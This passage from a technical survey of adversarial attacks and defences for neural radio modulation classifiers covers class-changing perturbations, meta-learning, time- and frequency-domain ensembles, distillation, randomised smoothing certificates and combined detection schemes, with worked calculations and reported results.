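Better training can't remove every error, because some permitted perturbations actually change the modulation. An attacker can turn 16QAM into genuine 64QAM, or 64QAM into 256QAM, by adding a weak QPSK signal with the right timing and carrier phase. For 16QAM, the added signal needs 5% of the original's power. Its data can be random, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the transmitter is sending.

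To any receiver, the attacked 16QAM signal then looks exactly like clean 64QAM. If $P$ denotes a probability, every classifier must satisfy

$$P(\text{label 16QAM} \mid \text{attacked 16QAM}) + P(\text{label 64QAM} \mid \text{clean 64QAM}) \le 1.$$

A classifier that recognises 90% of clean 64QAM signals can label at most 10% of these attacked 16QAM signals correctly.

An attacker who can perturb both classes needs even less power. Adding the QPSK signal to 16QAM at half amplitude and subtracting half of the corresponding component from 64QAM produces the same intermediate signal. Each perturbation has half the amplitude of the full QPSK signal, and so a quarter of its power. The next table gives the power needed for several pairs, relative to the first signal in each pair. The last column gives the SNR below which a perturbation no stronger than the noise can make the two signals identical.

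| Pair | Turn the first into the second | Make both meet halfway | SNR limit for meeting at PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64QAM and 256QAM | 1.2% | 0.3% | 25 dB |
| 16QAM and 64QAM | 5% | 1.25% | 19 dB |
| QPSK and 16QAM | 25% | 6.25% | 12 dB |
| BPSK and QPSK | 100% | 25% | 6 dB |

At the common test point of 10 dB SNR and 0 dB PNR, the attacker can therefore make the two signals in each of the first three pairs identical, so even an ideal receiver would have to guess between them.

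At low SNR the problem extends to all modulations. The difference between two unrelated signals of equal power has twice the power of either signal. A perturbation that moves one signal to the midpoint between them needs a quarter of that, which is half the signal's power. At a PNR of 0 dB the perturbation has as much power as the noise, so it can reach the midpoint whenever the SNR is below 3 dB. Robust accuracy averaged over a whole dataset therefore includes many signals for which no classifier could do well.

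Maroto and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment on RML2016.10a with perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB. After adversarial training, VT-CNN2 gave practically the same answer for 16QAM and 64QAM, even without an attack. The researchers suspect that the perturbation was strong enough to change the true class. The calculation above supports them, since the signals meet at 1.25% of the signal's power and the experiment allowed 1%. Noise and the short window of only 16 symbols could account for the small difference.

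They suggest making the permitted perturbation depend on the modulation and on the other classes the classifier must distinguish. A defender could also merge 16QAM and 64QAM into one class if the application allows it.

The ceiling explains only some of the published failures. When an attacker makes signals from two classes indistinguishable, a classifier can still get about half of them right on average. The adversarially trained transformers did much worse, failing almost completely under PGD. The calculations also assume that the attacker is synchronised with the symbols and, when moving both classes to a midpoint, knows the transmitted data. A third party who sends one repeating perturbation is far less able to change the true class.

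### What robust classifiers respond to

A modulation-classification network can be compared with a theoretical optimum, the maximum-likelihood classifier. This classifier computes how probable the received signal would be under each modulation and picks the modulation that makes it most probable. If it knows the exact statistics of the channel and noise, no other method makes fewer errors on average. When noise is the only distortion, the most efficient way to make a signal look like BPSK to this classifier is to move each symbol towards the nearest BPSK point. If a network relies on the same evidence, an attack on it should move the symbols similarly.

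Maroto and colleagues checked this with simulated signals in 16 digital modulations at an SNR of 20 dB. They trained VT-CNN2 on these signals with and without adversarial training, then used FGSM to perturb a BPSK signal and a QPSK signal towards the label BPSK at a PSR of −20 dB.

For the ordinary network, the perturbation moved the symbols of the BPSK signal in seemingly random directions. The network's confidence in its answer increased, although the signal came no closer to ideal BPSK. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbation reduced the spread of the symbols along the quadrature axis, where ideal BPSK has no component. It did not reduce the spread along the in-phase axis, which the optimal perturbation would have done. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, in which only BPSK and PAM4 have almost no quadrature component, so the quadrature axis is much more useful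 for identifying them.

The attack on the adversarially trained network moved the QPSK symbols further towards the BPSK points than the attack on the ordinary network did, yet only the ordinary network changed its label to BPSK.

The evidence is limited to constellation diagrams for two signals and one type of network, so it illustrates the idea but does not show how general it is. The diagrams also suggest a useful check that needs no new attack. If the perturbations that fool a network look like random scatter in the diagram, the network probably still depends on fragile features. Maroto and colleagues also expect robust features to carry over better to new channels, but they did not test this.

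### Learning to adapt from a few examples

Adversarial training prepares a network for the attacks and channels in its training data, while meta-learning trains it to adjust quickly to new ones. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) combined eleven network designs with five attack methods, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, to create 55 kinds of perturbation. They used 50 for training and kept five for the final test.

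Each kind of perturbation is a separate task $i$, with one set of signals for adapting (the support set) and another for checking the result (the query set). The algorithm first makes a trial update on the support set,

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta),$$

then changes the starting parameters $\theta$ so that the network does well after such an update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i').$$

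Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The result is a starting point from which a few labelled examples of a new attack are enough to improve the classifier's performance against that attack.

The researchers trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01A, using seven modulations that appear in both datasets, so the channel changed as well as the attack. To handle the new channel, they added domain adaptation, in which a second network is trained to identify a signal's dataset from the classifier's inner features, and the classifier is trained to produce features that prevent this. This works with both labelled and unlabelled signals. The table gives accuracy on attacked signals, converted from the published error rates.

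| Training on the first dataset | No adaptation | Adapted with 5 labelled signals per class | Adapted with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 37.6% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.0% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 53.5% | 60.9% |

Guessing among seven classes would be 14.3% accurate. Without any adaptation, the meta-trained network did better than a network given ordinary adversarial training and then adapted with five labelled signals per class. The meta-trained network needed five labelled signals per class to reach about the same accuracy as the adversarially trained network reached with 15 and a network trained on clean signals reached with 26. Adapting the meta-trained network took 0.46 seconds, compared with 1.75 for the adversarially trained one, but its initial training took longer, at 610 seconds compared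 with 420.

The "unseen" attacks are unseen combinations of an attack method and a network. Each method was used with eleven networks, so holding back five combinations can't exclude a whole method, and the classifier was trained on all five methods. The attacker computed every perturbation on substitute networks, not on the classifier itself. All the figures are for attacked signals, so they don't show how much meta-learning lowers accuracy on clean signals.

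The method needs labels, which limits where it is useful. Owfi and colleagues propose getting them from pilot signals, which suits a receiver that cooperates with the transmitter. A monitoring station could use only transmissions whose modulation it already knows. To adapt to an attack, it would also need the attacker to have perturbed some of those transmissions.

### Ensembles of time and frequency classifiers

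A perturbation that fools one network may do little to another. If two networks have loss gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ with an angle $\varphi$ between them, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along $g_1$ raises the second network's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_2\|_2\cos\varphi.$$

When $\cos\varphi = 0.3$, the attacker needs about eleven times as much power to raise that loss by the same amount as a perturbation along $g_2$ would. A defender can therefore benefit from combining networks whose gradients point in very different directions.

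One way to get such networks is to train some on I/Q samples and others on the discrete Fourier transform of the same window. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020), in *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, found that FGSM perturbations computed on a time-domain classifier transferred poorly to a frequency-domain one. At the strongest setting, 2% additive power, switching a convolutional network to frequency inputs raised accuracy by 53 percentage points.

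The transform removes neither information nor the perturbation, because it is reversible and preserves relative power. The two networks learn different rules because their inputs differ. A convolutional filter compares neighbouring samples when it slides along time and neighbouring parts of the spectrum when it slides along frequency.

A follow-up paper, *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021), tested transfer in both directions between time-domain and frequency-domain networks. At an SNR of 18 dB and a PNR of 5 dB, an FGSM attack on a time-domain convolutional network cut its accuracy to 39.14%, while the frequency-domain version still scored 89.50%. An attack on a frequency-domain network with convolutional and recurrent layers cut its accuracy to 31.03%, while its time-domain counterpart scored 94.25%. Attacks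 sometimes transferred better. On four modulations from RML2018.01A at a PNR of 10 dB, an attack that reduced one time-domain network to 25.87% also reduced its frequency-domain counterpart to 40.36%.

The researchers then averaged the probabilities from time-domain and frequency-domain networks of two designs, all trained with noisy copies of the signals. The attacker computed perturbations on a separate VT-CNN2 network. Under BIM at a PNR of 8 dB, the ensemble raised accuracy from 22.23% without a defence to 90.53%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members shared one design and one type of input, reached 25.94%, so averaging alone did little. A single classifier trained with noisy copies reached 47.86%, so a good part of the ensemble's gain may come from the noise in its training, and the rest from the differences between its members.

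These tests used four modulations at a time, chosen because networks could classify them almost perfectly in either form. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler built a similar ensemble of six networks for all eleven modulations of RML2016.10a. Above an SNR of −8 dB, their convolutional network was less accurate with frequency inputs than with I/Q samples. They suggest that the transform obscures time-domain features that help identify AM signals. Under a weak FGSM attack ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), the ensemble reached nearly 50% accuracy at high SNR, compared with over 60% for their two-step system, but the ensemble was more accurate between −10 and 5 dB.

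The larger problem is an attacker who knows the ensemble. Let $f_i$ be the time-domain networks, $h_i$ the frequency-domain ones and $F$ the matrix of the Fourier transform. The transform is linear, so the attacker can pass gradients back through it and compute one direction for all $2M$ members:

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\nabla_x L(f_i(x), y) + F^{\mathsf H}\,\nabla_X L(h_i(X), y)\right], \qquad X = Fx,$$

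where $F^{\mathsf H}$ is the conjugate transpose of $F$. Suppose an ensemble has eight members whose gradients are equally long and all at right angles to each other. A perturbation along this direction then raises each member's loss about 35% as far as a separate attack on that member would, and the attacker needs eight times the power, or 9 dB more, to make up for it. Real gradients are likely to agree to some extent, which lowers the cost. Sahay and colleagues designed the ensemble for attackers without this knowledge and did not test one who had it. Under the monitoring station's specification, where the attacker knows the defence, their figures say little about its robustness.

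The ensemble also helped little when the SNR was below 2 dB, because its members could not recognise the signals reliably even without an attack.

### Passing robustness to smaller networks

In image research, large networks tend to benefit more from adversarial training, but a cheap sensor may be unable to run one. Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that an image classifier could inherit much of its teacher's robustness even when distilled only on clean images. When the distillation also included attacked images, the students were more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same design.

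*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) adapts this to transformers that classify modulations. A small transformer learns to copy the attention weights that a large, robust one produces for attacked signals. This reduces the computation needed on the device, but Zhang and colleagues found that the method loses robustness when the perturbation is large.

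*Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (2022) also uses distillation, but with maximum likelihood as the teacher instead of a network. This is possible in radio because simulated training signals have known channel statistics. When a noisy window fits both 16QAM and 64QAM, such a teacher can give them similar probabilities, whereas an ordinary label would train the student to be certain of one.

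## Guaranteeing a stable answer by averaging over noise

An adversarially trained classifier may withstand every attack its designers try and still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that also holds against later attacks. The receiver adds random noise to many copies of a signal, classifies each one and takes the majority answer. A theorem then gives a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the majority answer cannot change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) contains the proof that radio researchers use, which gives larger radii than earlier proofs did for the same classifier.

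### Voting over noisy copies

Let $f$ be an ordinary signal classifier, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that the receiver adds to every number in the window. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ would pick most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(x+n) = c\bigr), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

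1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies and count how many get the label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of A at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. No other class can then have a probability above $p_B = 1 - p_A$.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

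The radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies. If $p_A$ is at least 0.90 and $p_B$ at most 0.10, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 1.28\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, this takes roughly 9,100 votes for A.

The theorem holds for any $f$, but a network trained without this much noise will seldom classify the noisy copies of a signal consistently. Designers therefore usually train it on signals with the same amount of added noise.

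### Why every attack within the radius fails

A small perturbation can change the output of $f$ arbitrarily, but $g$ depends on a whole distribution of noisy copies of the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small shift in the input cannot change this distribution much.

The proof makes "much" precise. When an attacker adds $\delta$ to the signal, the cloud keeps its shape and moves by $\delta$. The attacker would gain most if the boundary of class A were a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, because the shift would then carry copies out of class A and none into it. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary with the same starting probabilities costs A more votes. In this worst case, the shift lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises the runner-up's value by the same amount. The two classes tie when

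$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{R}{\sigma} = \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{R}{\sigma},$$

and solving for $R$ gives the formula above. In the example, a perturbation of length $\sigma$ leaves A with at least 61% of the votes, and one of length $1.28\sigma$ could bring it down to 50%.

This argument depends on $\delta$ only through its length, so the bound holds whether the attacker uses FGSM, PGD or any future method, and even if the attacker knows the weights and the value of $\sigma$. Without further knowledge of $f$, no better bound is possible, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

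In operation, the receiver can only certify the window it receives, which may already contain a perturbation. If that perturbation is smaller than the certified radius around the received window, the clean signal would have given the same answer.

### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even a classifier that never changes its answer gets a finite radius, because a finite sample cannot prove a probability of exactly one. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, which leads to these radii:

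| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.55σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A radius of $4\sigma$ would take about 220,000 copies. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certified classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds with 10,000 copies per recording. The median radius was $3.2\sigma$, the largest that 10,000 copies allow, at all four noise levels tested. The number of copies, rather than the classifier, therefore limited the radius for at least half of the certified recordings.

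### From a radius to a power ratio

A radius means little without the length of the signal vector $s$. The corresponding PSR in decibels is

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{R}{\|s\|_2}.$$

Park and colleagues show why the conversion matters. At $\sigma = 0.0025$, both of their datasets had a median radius of 0.008, which corresponds to a PSR of −84 dB for the keywords and −91 dB for the environmental sounds. The PSRs differ because all recordings were scaled to the same average power, but the environmental sounds lasted five seconds and the keywords only one, so the same radius was a smaller fraction of the longer vector. The classifier kept about 92% certified accuracy on the keywords, but only against extremely weak perturbations.

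Suppose a 128-sample radio window has a signal with Euclidean norm 1 and an SNR of 10 dB, and $\sigma = 0.02$. The added noise has an energy of $256 \times 0.02^2$, or about 0.1, which is about the same as the noise already present. With $p_A = 0.90$, the radius is 0.0256, a PSR of −32 dB. If all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.064, a PSR of −24 dB.

The certified perturbation is always much weaker than the added noise. The noise has an average energy of $256\sigma^2$, while the largest certified perturbation has an energy of $(3.2\sigma)^2$, or about $10\sigma^2$, which is 14 dB less. To certify a given PNR, the receiver therefore has to add a lot of noise, which lowers the SNR at which the classifier works. The next table shows the resulting SNR for a signal received at 10 dB.

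| Certified PNR | SNR of the copies if all 10,000 must agree | SNR of the copies if $p_A = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 9.0 dB | 5.9 dB |
| −14 dB | 7.0 dB | 1.4 dB |
| −10 dB | 4.6 dB | −2.2 dB |
| −4 dB | −0.4 dB | −8.0 dB |
| 0 dB | −4.2 dB | −12.0 dB |

The monitoring station's specification allows perturbations up to a PNR of 0 dB. To certify a window against all of them, the classifier would have to give the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies at an SNR of about −4 dB. Published accuracy figures at such SNRs are averages over windows, so they don't measure how consistently a network labels noisy copies of one window. For a perturbation with a PNR of −14 dB, the copies have an SNR of 7 dB, where current networks work almost as well as at 10 dB.

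Changing the network could not entirely remove this obstacle. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, an attacker can perturb a 16QAM signal and a 64QAM signal to the same point midway between them, so the two signals cannot both be certified with their correct labels against perturbations of that size.

With 1,024 samples per window, the gap between noise and certified perturbation grows from 14 to 23 dB. A longer window can still give a better certificate if the extra samples help the classifier tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument about images, which remain recognisable under stronger noise at higher resolution.

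### An early defence with noisy training data

Kim and colleagues brought smoothing to modulation classification in the study that introduced their channel-aware attacks. They trained VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a with $k$ noisy copies of each training window and tested it against attacks at an SNR of 10 dB.

With $k = 10$ and $\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every PNR tested. At $\sigma = 0.01$, it did better than the original against strong perturbations but worse against weak ones. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.001, using more copies made the classifier more robust but lengthened its training. Kim and colleagues plot these effects but do not report the gains as numbers. They attribute the absence of any loss at low noise to the small training set, which had fewer samples than the network had parameters, so extra copies helped in any case.

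Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ was probably too much because it is 4 dB stronger than the signal, whereas noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ is 16 dB weaker. These figures follow from Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's finding that an FGSM perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ is 10 dB weaker than the signal in this dataset, which implies that the signal has an $L_2$ norm of about 0.1.

Training with noise gives no guarantee by itself, so Kim and colleagues also had the classifier vote at test time on 20 noisy copies of each signal, with $\sigma = 0.001$. A second procedure from Cohen and colleagues then checked whether the top class's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. In one case, an attacker had perturbed a 64QAM signal to look like 16QAM. The vote was 14 to 6 for 64QAM. A lead at least that large would occur 11.5% of the time if the two classes were equally likely, so the classifier abstained.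 In another case, an attacker had aimed for 8PSK, and all 20 copies were classified as 64QAM.

Kim and colleagues call the second answer certified with 95% confidence. The test shows only that 64QAM is very probably the smoothed classifier's answer for that window. It gives no radius, and an attacker with more power could have made the classifier give all 20 copies the same wrong label. A radius computed from 20 unanimous votes at 95% confidence would be only $1.08\sigma$, or 0.0011. For a signal of length 0.1, a perturbation of that size has a PSR of −39 dB, far below those in their tests.

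### Filtering before or after the noise

The filtered smoothing of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues combines the vote with their low-pass filter. The order of the two steps changes the guarantee.

If the filter comes after the noise, it is the first layer of $f$. The theorem holds for any $f$, so the formula for $R$ stays the same. The filter can still enlarge the radius by making the votes more consistent. With the cut-off at index 20, it passes about a third of the power of white noise, so the noise reaching the network is almost 5 dB weaker, while the formula still uses the full $\sigma$.

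If the filter comes first, the smoothed classifier receives the filtered signal, and its radius $R_{\text{rs}}$ applies there. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues translate this back to the received signal with the filter's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the filter can increase the distance between two inputs:

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R = \frac{R_{\text{rs}}}{L},$$

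where $h$ is the filter. For a linear filter, $L$ is at most its highest gain at any frequency. A Butterworth filter with a gain of 1 at the carrier amplifies nothing, so $L = 1$ and the radius is the same as without the filter. Halving the gain would double $R$ on paper, but it would also halve the signal and leave it 6 dB weaker relative to the added noise.

The filter widens the guarantee for some perturbations, because the smoothed classifier's answer is stable whenever the filtered perturbation is shorter than $R_{\text{rs}}$. At index 40 the filter passes 6% of the power, so a perturbation confined to that frequency can exceed the general limit by 12 dB. The general limit still applies to an attacker who stays near the carrier, so the worst-case guarantee does not change.

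### A standard deviation or a variance of 0.001

To certify signals from RML2016.10a, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Their certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test windows that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. They found the best balance at "$\sigma = 0.001$", but also call this value the noise variance. The two readings lead to very different guarantees, shown here for a signal length of 0.1:

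| | Standard deviation 0.001 | Variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.001 | 0.0316 |
| Largest radius from 10,000 copies | 0.0032 | 0.101 |
| The same as a PSR | −30 dB | 0 dB |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.01 | zero for any classifier | may be above zero |
| Added noise relative to the signal | −16 dB | +14 dB |

The paper measures certified accuracy at radii such as 0.01 and 0.02. These radii fit only if 0.001 is the variance of the noise, because certified accuracy would be zero at both if it were the standard deviation.

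The variance reading also has a problem, because noise 14 dB stronger than the signal should leave a modulation classifier very little to work with, even after the filter has removed two thirds of the noise. Kim and colleagues found that noise with a third of that standard deviation degraded VT-CNN2's performance on the same dataset. The researchers may have rescaled the windows before adding noise, which would resolve the conflict. But the paper does not give the length of its signal vectors, so its radii cannot be converted reliably into power ratios.

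The certified accuracies appear only as curves, with no numbers in the text. The researchers report that the classifier trained with Gaussian noise did consistently better than the others, and that the version with a filter after the noise did better than adversarial training. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that filtered smoothing also outperforms ordinary smoothing in certified accuracy. The defence's accuracy gains under FGSM and PGD were measured against those particular attacks and carry no guarantee.

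### Newer work outside radio

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report certified accuracy from randomised smoothing for radio signal classifiers. Researchers have applied the method to other signals, including audio and, in *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), laser spectra. The audio study is the most useful for radio.

Park and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers changes in the representation that receives the noise. If a defender adds noise to a spectrogram, the certificate limits changes to the spectrogram but gives no definite limit for the waveform an attacker transmits. The Fourier transform of an I/Q window is an exception because it preserves lengths up to a constant factor. Processing after the noise, such as clipping or rescaling, becomes part of the certified classifier and can reduce accuracy. Clipping noisy keyword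 recordings lowered the share with a certificate from 92% to 80% at the lowest noise level.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with the results of actual attacks on a network traffic classifier. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper presents this as a sign that certificates from 200 copies are conservative. However, the attacks came from a substitute model, and the measured figure counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, both of which would widen the gap.

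### Limits of the guarantee

A certified answer is stable but may be wrong. A classifier that labels everything BPSK never changes its answer, and its certified radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct labels, but a monitoring station doesn't know the true label of a signal it has just received. At a 99.9% confidence level, up to one certificate in 1,000 may also be invalid on average.

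The guarantee covers additive perturbations of limited total energy, as *Position* (2025) notes in arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Many ordinary radio effects are large by this measure. Rotating a signal's carrier phase by 10 degrees changes it by 17% of its norm, a PSR of −15 dB, although the modulation stays the same. The −24 dB certificate in the earlier example covers rotations only up to 3.7 degrees, though the classifier may well tolerate larger ones.

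Added noise does the most harm when signals are already weak, because accuracy falls steeply below an SNR of 0 dB. Device fingerprints are even more vulnerable to it, because they are far weaker than the signal that carries them. Yuan and Sahay tested their fingerprint classifier, which takes 512 input numbers, against perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB. To certify the classifier's answer at that level with 10,000 noisy copies of the input, a receiver would have to add noise only 3 dB weaker than the signal, which would probably mask the fingerprint.

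An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than the radius may leave the top two classes almost tied, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the voting procedure will then often abstain. On unattacked images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Certification is too slow to keep up with a continuous recording. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image to classify 100,000 noisy copies on a large image dataset. Modulation classifiers are much smaller, but at the speed measured for the transformer with the indicator token, 10,000 copies of one window would take about 2.1 seconds. At a million samples a second, around 16,000 new windows arrive in that time. A vote over 100 copies takes 21 milliseconds, during which 164 windows arrive, so the station could use voting for selected signals and compute certificates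 later from stored samples.

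## Combining defences and choosing among them

None of the defences described so far keeps most labels correct when a strong attacker knows about it, so designers often use several at once. A second defence adds protection only if it stops perturbations that get past the first. It also takes computing time and sometimes lowers accuracy on unperturbed signals.

### What a second defence can add

Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of attacked signals. If their misses are independent, both miss the same signal only 9% of the time. If they miss the same signals, the combined miss rate stays at 30% and the second detector adds nothing. These figures apply to an attacker who ignores the detectors. An attacker who knows both will search for a single perturbation that evades both, and the combination fails on any signal for which one exists within the power limit.

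He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, carried out this search on image classifiers. They ran three published detectors together and flagged an input if any one of them did. The L2 norm a perturbation needed to change the label rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 when it also had to go undetected by all three, which in radio terms is 4.3 dB more power.

They also designed perturbations to evade one detector and tried them on the other two.

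| Perturbation designed to evade | Also evades A | Also evades B | Also evades C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a separate network that examines the image | – | 43% | 96% |
| B, a network that examines the classifier's inner layers | 51% | – | 92% |
| C, a measure of how unusual the last layer's features are | 21% | 18% | – |

Detector C adds little to A and B, because nearly every perturbation that evades either of them also evades C. A and B look more complementary, since each catches about half of the perturbations aimed at the other. Yet 4.3 dB was enough to defeat all three together, so finding that few perturbations evade both detectors when each is attacked separately is weak evidence that combining them gives a strong defence.

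False alarms also add up, so two detectors that each flag 5% of clean signals can together flag up to 10%. One defence may even undo another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) counts it as a conflict if a later defence overrides an earlier one's changes, as fine-tuning a robust classifier on ordinary signals could do. In radio, autoencoder pre-training by Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues likewise hid some attacks from a statistical detector.

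### Adversarial training with neural rejection

A more natural pairing is a classifier that resists perturbations and a detector for those that still fool it. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) combines a modified form of adversarial training with neural rejection, which rejects signals whose features lie far from those of the training examples.

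Ordinary adversarial training applies the same perturbation limit to every signal. A large limit distorts the class boundaries, because some signals lie so close to another class that no classifier can fit both the original and its perturbed version. The hybrid defence therefore gives each training signal $i$ its own limit $\varepsilon_i$. If PGD can fool the current network within that limit, the limit stays where it is. Otherwise it rises, up to a fixed maximum. The training label also becomes less certain as the limit grows:

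$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u,$$

where $y_i$ is the true label, $u$ comes from a uniform distribution and $c$ is a constant. This technique is called label smoothing. Individual limits suit modulation classification, where a perturbation that is harmless to BPSK can turn 16QAM into 64QAM.

The researchers expected the two parts to reinforce each other. In a plot of the network's last features, the classes were further apart after this training than after an earlier method that used label smoothing and added Gaussian noise, and the wider gaps leave more room for rejection.

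The experiment used the VT-CNN2 classifier and 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The PGD attack targeted the classifier and the rejection step together, and a rejected attack counted as a success for the defence. At a PNR of −10 dB, the network trained with the new method was 17 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the earlier method when neither could reject signals, and about 12 points more accurate when both could. Rejection therefore adds about five points less to the better-trained network, so the new training and rejection partly protect against the same attacks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of label smoothing from that of the individual limits.

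Zhang and colleagues also attacked an older combination, in which an adversarially retrained classifier worked alongside an autoencoder that flagged any signal it reconstructed badly. Its designers had tested it with attacks that targeted only the classifier. When PGD targeted both parts, the autoencoder-based detector was only 10% accurate. The hybrid outperformed adversarial retraining by 30 points at a PNR of −10 dB.

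Reported accuracy on clean signals was 74.5% without a defence, 75.5% with the new training, and 78.7% with both the new training and rejection. The 78.7% is surprising because the system's threshold rejects a tenth of clean signals. If that figure counts only accepted signals, the system correctly labels about 71% of all clean signals, slightly fewer than the undefended network.

### Deleting harmful samples and fine-tuning

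Dong and colleagues combine detection, repair and retraining in a method called SHAP-AFT. It works in four steps:

1. A detector network sorts the received signals. Those that look clean go to the original classifier.
2. The defender takes 330 attacked signals with known labels and estimates how much each of the 128 sample positions helped or hurt the correct answer.
3. The system deletes the few most harmful positions from every signal that the detector flagged.
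4. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with the same positions deleted. This copy labels the flagged signals.

The estimates in step 2 are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result fairly among its members. Here the members are the 256 input numbers, and the result $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct modulation. The Shapley value of input $i$ is its average effect when it joins a group $S$ of other inputs:

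$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs. With 256 inputs there are nearly $10^{77}$ such groups for each $i$, so nobody can compute the sum. Dong and colleagues use expected gradients instead:

$$\Phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

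The algorithm draws a reference signal $x'$ from another set of 330 attacked signals, and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets a point on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. It computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the two signals, and averages over many draws. The defender then adds the values for the I and Q parts of each sample and sums over all the labelled signals. Deleting every position with a negative total would remove too many, because a position that misleads the classifier about one modulation can help it recognise another.

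The detector recognised about 97% of clean signals. It caught nearly all medium- and high-strength PGD attacks and did worst against C&W. The table shows how much SHAP-AFT improved accuracy under BIM compared with the undefended classifier, for RML2016.10a signals with an SNR above 7 dB. The last two rows follow from the published attack settings.

| Stated limit $\varepsilon$ | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
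|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain under BIM, percentage points | 15 | 38 | 49 | 51 |
| Largest change BIM could make to a value | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Largest change PGD could make to a value | 0.0175 | 0.025 | 0.0325 | 0.04 |

At the highest strength, the gain was 34 points under PGD and 25 under FGSM. Under C&W, SHAP-AFT was over 20 points more accurate than either adversarial training or a classifier with random smoothing.

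The iterative attacks, BIM and PGD, were much weaker than their stated limits allowed. Both took only ten steps. BIM's steps ranged from 0.001 to 0.004, so its perturbation never reached half of $\varepsilon$. PGD's steps were always 0.001, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ three quarters of its possible movement came from the random noise it started with. Only FGSM used the full limit, and it produced the smallest of the three gains at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

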